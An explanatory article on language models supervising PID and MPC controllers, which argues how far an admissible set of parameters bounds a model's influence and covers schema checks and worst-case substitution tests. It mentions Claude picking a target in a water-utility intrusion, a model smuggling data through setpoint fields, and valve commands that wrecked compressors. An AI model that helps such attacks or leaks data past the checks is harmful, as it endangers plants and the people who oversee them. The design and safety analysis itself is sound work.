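# Language models that supervise classical controllers: how far the design limits the model's influence

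## How a language model comes to supervise a controller

In supervisory control by a language model, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, adjusts the settings of a conventional automatic controller but doesn't operate any machinery itself. Every few seconds or minutes, the model receives a description of how a physical process is running and returns a few values, such as a target temperature or a weight that trades speed against smoothness. Fixed code checks these values, and the controller uses them until the next set arrives, adjusting the valves, heaters or steering many times in between. Researchers have tried this on a simulated distillation column and in simulated traffic. Part of the appeal is the claim that a model without direct control of the machinery can do only limited harm to the process. How far this is true depends on what the controller does with the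 values it receives.

### Feedback in a heated tank

A controller might, for example, have to keep a tank of water at 60 °C in a 20 °C room. Control engineers call the tank the *plant*, meaning the physical process being controlled. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the water temperature. The controller subtracts this reading from the target, or *setpoint*, to get the error, which it uses to compute a power level for the heater, the actuator. The water warms, the reading changes, and the loop repeats, perhaps once a second.

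In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) says he defines control for his students as the active use of inputs to counteract disturbances, so that outputs stay close to their setpoints. The disturbances make a controller necessary. If nobody ever opened a window or poured in cold water, someone could work out the right heater power once and leave it alone.

Most controllers of this sort are PID controllers, which add up three terms:

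u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e is the error and u is the heater power. The three constants are *gains*, which set how strongly the controller responds to the present error (proportional), the error accumulated so far (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers were PID.

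The proportional term alone is not enough, because it leaves the water short of its target. Suppose the heater needs 1% of its full power for every degree the water is above room temperature, so that 40% holds it at 60 °C. With only the proportional term and a gain of 10% per degree, the water settles at about 56.4 °C, where the 3.6-degree error produces 36% power, just enough to hold that temperature. Doubling the gain reduces the error to 1.9 degrees but doesn't remove it. In an example from Åström and Murray, raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the remaining error from half of the requested change to about a sixth, but it also makes the response more oscillatory, and at a gain of 8 the loop is unstable.

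The integral term removes the shortfall. It keeps growing while the water is too cold, so the heater power can settle only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray prove this without assuming a linear plant, provided that a steady state exists. The controller will follow a bad setpoint just as precisely, so if someone changes the target to 95 °C, it will bring the water to 95 °C.

Model predictive control (MPC) is the other common kind of controller, useful where several variables interact. According to Skogestad, it came out of industrial work in the 1970s, and refineries and petrochemical plants commonly used it by the end of the 1980s. An MPC controller contains a mathematical model of the plant. At each step, it searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective function over a short future period, subject to constraints. It applies only the first action, then measures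 again and repeats the search. The objective function is typically a weighted sum of quantities the engineer wants to keep small, such as distance from the setpoint and abrupt changes of input. Someone has to choose the weights, which play roughly the same role as the gains in a PID controller.

### The slow layer and the fast one

Large plants arrange their controllers in layers, of which Skogestad describes three. An optimisation layer picks economically good operating targets. A supervisory layer follows those targets and sends setpoints to a regulatory layer, mostly PID controllers, which holds the plant at those setpoints. *Cascade control*, in which one controller's output is another's setpoint, was already widely used in the 1930s. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), economic decisions are made every few hours or days, while regulatory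 action happens within seconds. Because the layers run at different speeds, engineers can handle them separately and lose little performance.

Skogestad also notes that industrial plants usually have no automatic optimisation layer, and that people often make the decisions above the regulatory layer. A language model that sets targets may therefore replace an operator's judgement rather than other software.

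One reason to have a language model supervise a controller, according to *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), is that the controller stays the same after commissioning while equipment ages and objectives change, and it makes little use of the knowledge in logs, manuals and technical literature. A language model can read all of those. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, adds that retuning a model-based controller each time the operating conditions shift is expensive.

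The model is kept in the slow layer mostly because of its defects as a controller. It is too slow: in *LanguageMPC*, Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 guide a simulated car and measured an average delay of about 2.5 seconds per decision, in which a car at 50 km/h covers some 35 metres. It can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Du and Chan (2026), in their survey of the field, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, stress that it has no stability properties of its own. An engineer can calculate which gains will make a PID loop on a known plant oscillate, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a language model. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) lists recurring cost among the further drawbacks of hosted models, and that cost grows with call frequency. One call a second makes 86,400 calls a day, compared with 288 at one call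 every five minutes. Rosenthal thinks an interval of five to fifteen minutes leaves enough time for inference.

### What the model hands over

Du and Chan put the arrangement into two equations. Simplified to a single plant, they read:

θ(tₖ) = Λ( D(tₖ), c(tₖ) )

u(t) = κ( x(t); θ(tₖ) ) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Λ is the language model. At each update time tₖ, it receives data D (measurements, event logs, a task description) and context c (goals in ordinary language, earlier exchanges), and returns a parameter vector θ. κ is the fast, deterministic *inner controller*, which computes the actuator signal u from the plant's current state x. The model's output appears in the second equation only as a setting of κ. For the tank, θ might be a setpoint and three gains. In other systems, it can include constraints, a choice of operating mode, or thresholds for when to act.

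Between updates, θ stays fixed while x keeps changing. If a PID loop runs once a second and the model is called every five minutes, the inner controller acts 300 times on each set of parameters. If a call fails or times out, the controller keeps using the previous θ. The gap between updates can't be shorter than the model's inference time, and the data used to choose a new θ are at least that old when it takes effect.

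Control theory has long dealt with slow supervisors that produce parameter vectors. According to Du and Chan, a language model differs from the usual supervisor in three ways: its output is random, is discrete because the model writes numbers as tokens, and may be wrong. They write the output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. From there they sketch a stability argument, which they offer as a design template rather than a theorem.

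### One cycle, start to finish

Rosenthal's system illustrates the equations. Its plant is a simulated distillation column, a 40-stage tower that separates a two-component mixture into a top product and a bottom product. The parameters are two purity targets, one for each product. A new cycle begins every five minutes.

Ordinary code first writes a structured prompt containing the compositions at both ends, the positions of the manipulated inputs, the running total of control error and the condition of the feed. It then calls the language model once through its programming interface. The model must reply in JSON, a plain text format for labelled data, with exactly three entries: `y_D_target` for the top, `x_B_target` for the bottom, and a `rationale` in words. A strict parser reads the reply.

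A rule-based check, which uses no language model, then tests whether both targets lie within physical bounds and whether the top target exceeds the bottom one. If it didn't, the column would have to separate the mixture the wrong way round to meet the targets. For example, if the model proposes 0.99 for the top and 0.01 for the bottom, the pair passes. A rate limiter then moves the setpoints gradually towards the new values, and the inner controller, an MPC in the main experiments, adjusts the flows. If the model had swapped the two numbers, the check would have sent the proposal back for revision, this time with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

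The model gets at most two revisions per cycle. After that, the code reissues the last pair it accepted and logs the event. If this happens in the first cycle, no such pair exists and the run aborts. A lost connection also ends the run, whereas Du and Chan's formulation would keep the old parameters and continue. Rosenthal's choice makes sense for an experiment because it guarantees that every recorded cycle came from the stated model and configuration. An operating plant would still need something to hold the process while the model was unavailable.

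### Four places for a language model

Du and Chan distinguish four positions that a model can occupy around a control loop, and arrange them by how tightly each couples the model to the fast loop:

1. **Interpreter.** The model turns logs, goals and other loose information into a formal goal or an estimate of the plant's state. It might read the tank's maintenance notes and conclude that the thermometer reads two degrees low.
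2. **Supervisor.** The model sets θ. It might lower the tank's setpoint to 55 °C overnight.
3. **Planner.** The model breaks a job into tasks or coordinates several machines. It might decide that one tank should fill and heat while another drains.
4. **Direct controller**, which Du and Chan call an in-loop policy. The model issues the heater power itself.

Du and Chan argue that guarantees weaken as the coupling tightens. They place RT-2, a model that drives a robot directly on a sub-second time scale, at the tightest end, with essentially no formal guarantees. *Large Language Models for Control* also explores the direct role. The order of the middle two roles, planner and supervisor, is open to argument. A planner that assigns tasks once an hour seems less tightly coupled to the heater than a supervisor that rewrites PID gains every minute, and Du and Chan later put both in one class.

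In Du and Chan's view, using a language model as a supervisor is the best available trade-off between performance and safety for current deployments, provided that a certified inner controller keeps the plant stable and a filter screens the parameters before the controller uses them.

### The systems of 2023 and after

The supervisory label fits two early papers only loosely. In *LLM Adaptive PID Control for B5G Truck Platooning Systems* (June 2023), de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues simulated two trucks driving in convoy, with a PID controller keeping the distance between them. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, predicted the controller's gains from synthetic data, although the title suggests that a language model tuned the controller. GPT-3.5-turbo received the state of the loop every 100 time steps and wrote performance updates for engineers. On Du and Chan's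 scale, that makes it an interpreter at most. De Zarzà and colleagues state that they did no formal stability analysis.

In *LanguageMPC*, first posted in October 2023 and revised since, GPT-3.5 reads a text description of the traffic and makes a decision every few seconds. Between decisions, a model predictive controller (MPC) steers and accelerates the car. The language model selects the MPC's cost weights from a pool that the designers fixed beforehand. It also picks an interval of acceleration and steering. The midpoint of that interval becomes an "action bias", and the cost function penalizes departures from it. Sha and colleagues used intervals because language models handle exact numbers poorly.

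Sha and colleagues tested the system in simulation on five kinds of traffic situation, with 25 scenes of each. An MPC with fixed weights collided 13 times. With the language model supervising the MPC, there were three collisions, all in emergency obstacle avoidance, although they report none in the accompanying text. They concede that the language model may respond too slowly to events that unfold in less than a second.

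The model in *LanguageMPC* also decides which surrounding vehicles need attention, and the code sets the data for all the others to zero before the MPC computes its cost. This matters for the safety claim because the cost term that keeps the car away from other vehicles uses the same data. A wrong choice could remove a vehicle from the calculation altogether, and no sensible choice of weights would restore it. Sha and colleagues call the model's influence soft because it shapes a cost and does not command an action, but that description fits the weights better than the filtering of vehicles.

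Their own partial tests suggest that the filtering helped less than the weights did. At intersections without signals, the overall cost (a composite of delay and safety penalties) fell from 235.6 to 167.8 when the model supplied only weights and action bias, to 218.5 when it only selected vehicles and predicted their paths, and to 145.7 when it did all of these. At roundabouts, selection and prediction alone made no difference.

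Work on language models and control has picked up since 2023, according to the history of the two fields in *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026). *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* lists several lines of this work: hosted models that adjust PID controllers from a supervisory position, fine-tuned models that estimate parameters for nonlinear MPC, and small models that write MPC cost functions. In much of the other work, models draft controller code or designs before a plant runs, and engineers verify them by conventional means. Rosenthal also describes a system by Nogueira and Skogestad that puts one language-model agent on each loop of the regulatory layer rather than in a supervisory position. A fixed priority order settles every conflict between constraints, whatever the agents propose. Formal proofs are still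 widely lacking, which Du and Chan call the field's central open problem.

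## What it means to limit the model's influence

A proof needs a precise claim to prove. The weak claim is that a language model in the supervisor's position will rarely do damage. The strong claim is that it can't do damage, whatever text it returns. Only the strong claim puts a limit on the model, and it needs four premises:

1. The model can affect the plant only through the listed parameters.
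2. Only values in the *admissible set*, the values that the checking code lets through, take effect.
3. Every permitted sequence of such values keeps the plant in its *safe set*, the states that the designers have declared acceptable, given a correct plant model and sound sensors.
4. The safe set excludes every outcome that matters.

Therefore, no output of the model can cause such an outcome. If Θ is the admissible set and S is the safe set, premise 2 is that θ(tₖ) ∈ Θ at every update, and premise 3 is that this keeps x(t) ∈ S at every moment. The conclusion follows from the premises, so it can be false only if at least one of them is false.

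Premise 1 requires a complete list of the ways the model can affect the controlled system. In *LanguageMPC*, the list must include both the cost weights and the choice of which vehicles the controller takes into account. The list for Rosenthal's distillation column contains only two purity targets, but the model also writes a rationale, and it can affect the column through an engineer who reads that rationale and acts on it.

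The checking code has to make premise 2 true. This is probably the easiest part, since the code can be short and contains no language model, but many commercial freezers seem to have no such code. In October 2026, attackers broke into refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* cites a report in Le Monde that they changed freezer settings in one shop from −22 °C to 150 °C. A second wave followed in early November, when a Swedish supermarket found its fridges and freezers set to 50 °C. According to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), experts saw no evidence that AI was involved, but a setpoint has the same effect on the food whether a person or a model chooses it. In ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to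 50°C*, Patrick Lamplmair of the security company Tributech argued that equipment should check every setpoint against physical limits, whoever sends it.

A limit on the setpoint would have stopped the 50 °C instruction, but it wouldn't have helped the Belgian shops attacked the same day. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the attackers there switched the evaporators, which do the cooling, to defrost mode. Freezers have to defrost now and then, so a usable admissible set will normally contain that command. The food spoils only if the defrosting goes on too long. Premise 3 therefore covers sequences of values, including their timing, and checking values one at a time can't establish it.

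The controller also depends on accurate sensors. If the thermometer in the hot-water tank reads two degrees low, the integral term will drive the reading to 60 °C and the water to 62 °C. Attackers can also falsify sensor data. Food & Drink Business reports that researchers at the security firm Claroty found flaws in two widely used refrigeration controllers that would let an attacker manipulate the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures. Both manufacturers have since released fixes.

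Unlike the other premises, premise 4 cannot be settled by calculations on the plant, because it compares the safe set with what people care about. For example, if engineers define a freezer's safe set only by the pressures its compressor can withstand, the freezer can count as safe even when the fish inside has thawed.

### Safety without trust in the model

None of the four premises mentions how good the model is. This separates the argument from the stability sketch that Du and Chan offer, which assumes that large values of the model's error δ are rare:

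P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

For any error size ε, the function β bounds the probability that the model's error exceeds ε. If the controller's output changes at most in proportion to changes in its parameters, a bounded error disturbs the actuator signal by a bounded amount. The argument also requires *input-to-state stability*, which means that a bounded disturbance pushes the plant only a bounded distance off course, and a smaller disturbance pushes it less far. The plant's eventual deviation then grows with the size of the model's error and with the time between calls.

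The value of β is hard to know. An engineer can estimate it from past prompts, but that estimate is a poor guide to how the model will handle a fault new to the model or a log entry that someone has written to mislead it. Even if only one answer in a thousand is badly wrong, a model that answers every five minutes will produce a bad one about every three and a half days.

An admissible set replaces this estimate with a guaranteed limit. Suppose the tank's checking code accepts only setpoints from 50 to 65 °C and the ideal setpoint lies in that range. The model's error then can't exceed 15 degrees, whichever model it is and whatever prompt it received. But the designers have to prepare for the full 15 degrees, even if a good model almost never errs by more than two.

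Because the argument doesn't rely on the model's quality, it should still hold if the model is replaced. Any system said to limit its supervisor's influence can therefore be given a *substitution test*, which replaces the language model with a generator that picks parameters at random, or with one that uses complete knowledge of the plant to pick the most harmful values available. The plant may run badly, but it must remain safe. If it doesn't, or if nobody can say whether it would, its safety depended on the model's judgement. The replacement must have every channel that the model had, including any free text that people read, because otherwise the test assumes premise 1.

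Most trials of language-model supervisors measure the model's skill rather than the limits on its influence. Sha and colleagues' collision counts, for example, are evidence that GPT-3.5 chose well in their simulated traffic. To test how far their design limits the supervisor, they would have needed to give the controller the worst weights in the pool and the worst action bias, and hide the nearest vehicle from it.

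### A mass that overshoots its limits

A small example shows how premise 3 can fail while premises 1 and 2 hold. A controller positions a mass on a rail by pulling it towards a setpoint r, much as a spring would, with a little friction:

x'' = −k(x − r) − 0.2x'

Here x is the position, x' the velocity and x'' the acceleration. The gain k sets how hard the controller pulls. The supervisor chooses r, and the checking code accepts any value between −1 and 1. If r stays constant, the mass comes to rest at r, so its resting positions also lie between −1 and 1. There are two walls further out, at −2.4 and 2.4.

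Suppose the mass has settled at −1 and the supervisor moves the setpoint to 1. The mass starts two units short of its target, gathers speed and arrives too fast to stop. Without friction, it would swing as far past the target as it had started short of it, reaching 3. With friction, a move from an old setpoint r₀ to a new setpoint r₁ produces a first peak at

r₁ + (r₁ − r₀) · exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²)), where ζ = 0.1 / √k

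The damping ratio ζ measures friction relative to the strength of the pull. With k = 1, the exponential is about 0.73 and the mass would peak near 2.46, so it hits the wall. With k = 4, the exponential is about 0.85 and the peak is near 2.71. The stronger pull stores four times as much energy over the same distance and completes the swing in half the time, so friction removes a smaller share of that energy.

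Both setpoints were admissible, and the mass could have rested at either one indefinitely, but moving between them caused the collision. Bounding the command therefore does not bound the state. The mass can travel even further than 2.71 if the setpoint or gain changes again in mid-swing.

The example also shows why the substitution test needs a worst-case generator as well as a random one. If k = 1 and a random generator draws each setpoint uniformly from the permitted range, letting the mass settle between draws, only about one move in 1,500 hits a wall. A trial of 100 moves would most likely finish without a collision, so the design would appear to pass. The worst-case generator causes a collision by choosing −1 and then 1.

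The designers could repair the system in several ways. They could limit r to between −0.97 and 0.97, which is just enough to keep the mass from hitting a wall in a single move. They could install a command governor, which is fixed code that trims or delays setpoint changes. Or they could add friction. Raising the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 2, with k = 1, eliminates the overshoot, and a mass that starts at rest inside the permitted range then stays inside it whatever setpoints follow. This holds only while k stays at 1, so whether a range of setpoints is safe depends on which gains the supervisor may use with it. If the supervisor may also set k to 4, the same move from −1 to 1 overshoots again, to about 1.33.

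### Four measures of influence

The range of allowed values is the obvious measure of a supervisor's influence, because anyone can read it off the checking code. *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (2019) applies a version of this measure to cyberattacks. An attacker controls a fixed share α of the actuators' range and tries to drive the plant out of its permitted states, while the defender uses the remaining 1 − α to keep it within them. The result depends on the plant as well as on α. The mass on the rail is more vulnerable in one respect, because its controller follows a bad setpoint instead of opposing it.

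The *reachable set* contains every state that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce, so premise 3 means that the reachable set fits inside the safe set. For the mass, a state consists of a position and a velocity. When k = 1, the reachable set extends at least to position 2.46, although the setpoints stop at 1.

Reachable sets can keep growing with time. According to *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021), a linear system's reachable set approaches a finite limit if the inputs are bounded and the system settles to rest without input. The mass meets this condition because of its friction, as long as k doesn't change. It would therefore stay within some finite distance of the centre however long a hostile supervisor acted, but it could still hit the walls unless they are further away than that distance.

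A designer can also work backwards from the states to avoid. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) proposes tightening the limits on a system's actuators until the system can no longer reach any dangerous state. Calculating the exact set of reachable states is intractable, so the method encloses it in an ellipsoid, which usually includes some unreachable states too. The system can't reach danger if the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, but an overlap is inconclusive because the system may be unable to reach any of the states in it.

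These three papers study linear systems in which an attacker tampers with the actuator signal, so their results apply only partly to language-model supervisors. The results apply to a supervisor that sets r, because r enters the equation of the mass as an added push of size k·r. They don't directly apply to one that sets the gain k, because k multiplies the position, and a mass whose gain keeps changing is no longer the kind of system the papers analyse.

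A third measure is loss of performance, meaning how much worse the plant runs, by some agreed criterion, with the model's settings than with the best ones. In the tank from the previous section, each degree takes 1% of the heater's power, so a setpoint of 65 °C when 60 °C is enough wastes five percentage points. Owners care about this number, and it's easy to estimate from operating records. It is a weaker measure of danger because averaging can hide a brief but harmful event. If the criterion is the average squared distance of the mass from the centre of the rail, a supervisor that holds r at 1 all day scores 1. A supervisor that holds r at −1 until noon and then switches to 1 would score almost the same on a rail without walls, but on the actual rail it causes a collision just after noon.

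The fourth candidate, information rate, measures how many bits per second the model sends to the controller, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. A field with 100 possible levels carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Two such fields carry 13.3 bits, so one update every five minutes gives a rate of about 0.044 bits per second, or less than 500 bytes a day. This low rate limits how quickly a model could smuggle data out through those fields.

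Limiting the bit rate doesn't limit the physical effect. One bit can open a valve, and the result depends on the pressure behind it. On the rail, a supervisor that can choose only −1 or 1 sends one bit per update and can push the mass to 2.46 in a single move. With 100 levels between −0.1 and 0.1, each update carries over six times as much information, but a single move from rest peaks below 0.25. Lowering the bit rate can even make the physical effect worse if designers do so by removing the moderate settings and leaving the extremes.

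Of the four, only the reachable set bears directly on the safety claim. It is also the hardest to compute, and it is only as accurate as the plant model used.

### Three wrecked compressors

In May 2026, an Israeli food producer called in refrigeration engineers because its cold rooms and freezers were warming up. The engineers expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the login credentials, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributed the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a persona directed by the Iranian state.

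Both of the site's refrigeration systems used carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. In these systems, a compressor squeezes the gas, a gas cooler removes the heat, and valves control the pressure in the gas cooler and in a receiver further along the circuit. Liquid can wreck the compressor, which is built for gas.

On the newer system, the intruder switched the gas cooler and receiver valves from automatic to manual and fixed them open. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), which relays Profero's findings, adds that the intruder also opened the valves that feed the cold rooms. The refrigerant then circulated freely, and liquid carbon dioxide entered the compressors and broke them. Cooling Post reports three destroyed compressors. The plant also vented carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. The replacement compressors differed from the old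 ones, so the engineers spent most of a week reworking much of the system.

No malware ran on the controllers. Manual mode is a normal function, and "open" is a valid valve position. A schema check, which tests whether a command has the right fields, types and ranges, would have passed every valve command. If a designer included valve modes among the parameters a language model could set, the model could affect the compressors with only a few bits of output.

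The case is weaker evidence about valve commands alone than it first appears, because the intruder had far more access than any sensible design would give a supervisor. On the newer system, the intruder also wiped the controller's configuration, including the assignments linking its inputs to temperature and pressure sensors. The published accounts don't establish whether the open valves would have destroyed the compressors if all the original protections had been working. The attack as carried out would have failed against a system that exposes only two setpoints, because premise 1 would not hold.

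In the older system, the intruder changed only setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits, and the engineers had it running again the same night. Kaspersky ICS CERT writes that the changes would have led to product damage if the staff hadn't noticed them. A warming cold room gives people some time to react, at least if they find out. Alarm limits and protection thresholds should therefore stay off the supervisor's list. A proof of premise 3 may well rely on them, and a supervisor that could rewrite them could invalidate the proof.

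Sending the valve commands took little skill. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* points out that almost anyone can send a write command to an industrial controller, but few people know which valve positions will flood a compressor. The same summary by Kaspersky describes ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, whose developers evidently lacked some of the skill they needed. It contains a function for raising chlorine levels, but an error in its targeting check makes the program delete itself before that function can run.

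This scarcity is a reason to distrust a substitution test that uses only random settings. A random generator has no information about refrigeration, so it would rarely hit on a harmful combination of valves. A language model may have a good deal of such knowledge, and its ability to use manuals and technical literature is one reason to use it as a supervisor. So far, the evidence that this knowledge helps an attacker is thin. In an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target, but the password guessing that followed failed. Recognising a gateway is also much easier than wrecking a compressor. But running a refrigeration plant competently requires knowledge of which settings to avoid, so a random generator is a poor stand-in for a model that can do it.

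## Checking the model's output before it is used

Premise 2 requires that only admissible values take effect, whatever text the model returns. Designers can restrict the text as the model generates it (*constrained decoding*), or they can run fixed code on the finished reply. Only the fixed code can establish premise 2 by itself, because constrained decoding often runs on the model provider's servers, outside the plant owner's control, and providers list cases in which it fails.

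### Masking tokens

A language model writes one *token*, a short piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token. Together AI's *Structured outputs* explains that in constrained decoding, an engine assigns a score of minus infinity to every token that would break the required format, so those tokens have zero probability of being drawn.

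The developer usually describes the format in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields, types and limits of a JSON document, and the engine turns this description into a grammar. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that then produces the reply. The engine reads the text so far, works out which tokens the grammar allows next and masks the rest. The software draws one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until it draws the token that ends the reply.

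Suppose the tank's setpoint must be a whole number from 50 to 65, and each digit is one token. The first digit must be 5 or 6. If it is 6, the second must be from 0 to 5. The number must end after two digits. The finished reply parses, and its setpoint is in range.

Using the mask to enforce the allowed range can hide the model's errors. If the model gives a first digit of 9 a probability of 90%, 5 a probability of 6% and 6 a probability of 4%, the engine masks the 9, and the software draws 5 with a probability of 60% or 6 with a probability of 40%. Without the mask, the output would probably have been something like 95, and an engineer could have seen that the model had misunderstood the task. Instead, the log contains an ordinary setpoint. For a supervisor, it may be better to leave the range out of the mask and check it afterwards, so that the error stays visible.

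Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a mask that corrupts a number. A model is about to answer "89,000", but the mask blocks the comma, and the model writes 890000 instead of 89000.

Geng and colleagues found that constraining a model's output did not reduce its accuracy. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model three kinds of reasoning problem, with and without constraints, using four engines to enforce them. With constraints, accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. On a puzzle about shuffled objects it went from 52.6% to between 52.6% and 55.9%, and on one about the last letters of names from 50.7% to between 51.2% and 54.0%. They also cite earlier work that found a decline, which a critic blamed on poor prompts and schemas. The differences are small, only one small model was tested, and none of the tasks involved choosing a setpoint.

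The format in that test had a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, and the order probably matters. A model writes from left to right, so a rationale that comes after the numbers can't help it choose them. *Structured outputs* notes that Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional rationale ends up after the required setpoints even if the developer listed it first.

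### Which services enforce a range

The large providers differ in their support for numeric limits. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists minimum and maximum as supported keywords, except for fine-tuned models. This is a change from an earlier version of strict mode. In the forum thread *New Function Calling with "Strict" has a problem with "minimum" integer type*, a developer reports that strict mode rejected minimum, and an OpenAI employee confirms that some keywords were not supported. Google's *Structured outputs* also lists both limits as supported, but tells developers to validate the values in their own application.

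Anthropic doesn't support numeric limits during decoding. A developer who sends a raw schema containing a maximum gets an error. Most of its client libraries remove the limit before sending the schema and add it to the field's description as text, where the model can read it but nothing enforces it. Some then check the finished reply against the original schema. AWS also lists numeric limits as unsupported in its Bedrock service. Among open-source servers, mistral.rs' *Get structured output* says that the output will match the schema, and its example includes a limited range of whole numbers.

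If a provider doesn't support a limit in the schema, an error is better for the developer than silence, because it shows up on the first call. dottxt, which sells its own structured-output service, reported in February 2026 that Google's Gemini silently ignored properties it didn't support. Limits can also disappear before they reach the provider. The blog post *AI SDK Google silently strips minItems maxItems* traces a schema through version 3.0.52 of a client library for Google's models. The library copies only certain keywords into the request and leaves out minimum and maximum. A developer could set a maximum of 65 in the schema and get no error, even though the library never sends that limit to the provider.

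Geng and colleagues found much the same split among open-source engines in January 2025. They used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of test cases, one for each feature of the language. XGrammar let through at least one invalid document in 38 categories, compared with one category for Guidance. XGrammar also rejected far fewer schemas outright, with compilation errors in only 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. The engines may have changed since, but an engine can accept nearly every schema without enforcing everything the schemas specify.

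The guarantee has exceptions even for a fully supported schema. According to Anthropic, a reply may break the schema if the model refuses the request or the text reaches its length limit. A refusal arrives with status code 200, the usual web code for success, so a program that checks only for failed requests would treat it as a normal answer. The service may also change the capitalisation of a value chosen from a fixed list, without warning. OpenAI describes the same exceptions for refusals and truncated replies.

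Speed matters less here. Compiling a new schema delays the first call, and Anthropic allows up to 180 seconds for this, but the compiled grammar is then cached for 24 hours after its last use. A supervisor that runs every five minutes would therefore rarely have to wait for the same schema to compile again.

### Five replies from a tank supervisor

Suppose the hot-water tank's supervisor must return four fields:

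```
mode         "normal" or "eco"
setpoint_c   whole number from 50 to 65
hold_min     whole number from 5 to 720
until        time of day
```

The local code applies two further rules. Eco mode requires a setpoint of 55 °C or less, and the holding time, counted from now, must end at the time in `until`. It is 19:00, and an engineer has written in the log that the relief valve is under repair, so the tank must stay at 55 °C or below until 07:00. A correct reply is:

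```
{"mode": "eco", "setpoint_c": 55, "hold_min": 720, "until": "07:00"}
```

Here are five incorrect ones:

| Reply | Mistake | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| `{"mode": "eco", "setpoint_c": 55,` | The text breaks off | Parser |
| eco, 95, 720, 07:00 | Setpoint too high | Range check |
| eco, 55, 12, 07:00 | Hours instead of minutes | Time rule |
| eco, 64, 720, 07:00 | Mode and setpoint disagree | Mode rule |
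| normal, 65, 720, 07:00 | Ignores the faulty valve | None |

The wrong unit is harder to catch than the table suggests. Twelve is a legal number of minutes, so the range check accepts it. The time rule rejects it only because the designer asked for the same information twice. If the model had also written 19:12 in the last field, the reply would have passed. An example schema in OpenAI's documentation has the same problem with temperatures. It accepts any value from −130 to 130 in Fahrenheit or Celsius, so it accepts both 100 °F, the temperature of a hot afternoon, and 100 °C, the boiling point of water.

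A schema can express some rules that relate one field to another. For example, the designer could define two permitted forms of reply, one for eco mode with a maximum of 55 and one for normal mode with a maximum of 65. But JSON Schema has no standard keyword for comparing two numbers in the same document, so Rosenthal's requirement that the top purity target exceed the bottom one needs ordinary code. Any rule about gains that are safe individually but unstable in combination also needs ordinary code.

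The last reply passes every check because 65 °C is an acceptable setting when the valve works. *Taming Large Language Models via Scripted Interactions* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that constrained decoding guarantees the structure of the output but not its soundness. A further check on the text would help only if the code could understand the engineer's note. The engineer can instead solve the problem by lowering the maximum to 55 °C until the valve works again. Someone other than the model must update the admissible set as the condition of the plant changes.

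A range check can look correct and still let an invalid value through. Python's standard JSON parser accepts NaN ("not a number") as a numeric value, although the JSON standard doesn't allow it. Any <, >, <= or >= comparison with NaN is false. Code that rejects a setpoint if it is below 50 or above 65 will therefore let NaN through to the controller, while code that accepts a setpoint only if it is at least 50 and at most 65 will stop it.

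A strict schema also forces the model to answer when it has no basis for one. If the thermometer has failed and the prompt contains no temperature, the model must still fill in all four fields, including the setpoint. OpenAI warns that the model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can produce invented values. It suggests telling the model to return empty parameters in such cases. For the tank, the designer could add a third mode, "no change", but the model could then keep an old setting.

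### After a rejection

The code has to do something with a bad reply, and each option leaves the model some influence.

**Clipping** replaces the value with the nearest permitted one, so 66 becomes 65. This is sensible for a small excess but not for a large one, because the further a value is above the limit, the less reason there is to treat it as a request for the highest setting. For example, if the model gives 55 °C in Fahrenheit, it outputs 131, and clipping turns this into 65, the hottest setting available.

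**Rejecting and retrying** gives the model more chances to get a value accepted. A generator that draws whole numbers at random from 0 to 100 produces a value from 50 to 65 about 16% of the time. With two retries, as in Rosenthal's system, that rises to about 40%. The accepted values are still admissible, so premise 2 holds, but the checks block fewer bad replies than their single-try rejection rate suggests. Retries also take time, and error messages give the model some information about the limits.

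**Holding the last accepted value** still leaves the model some influence, because the model chose that value and can prolong it by sending invalid output. A setpoint of 65 °C that made sense for an hour may stay in force all night. In Rosenthal's distillation trial, the fallback value itself drifted. The code should also recheck a held value whenever the limits change, because a held setpoint of 65 °C is no longer admissible if the engineer lowers the maximum to 55 °C.

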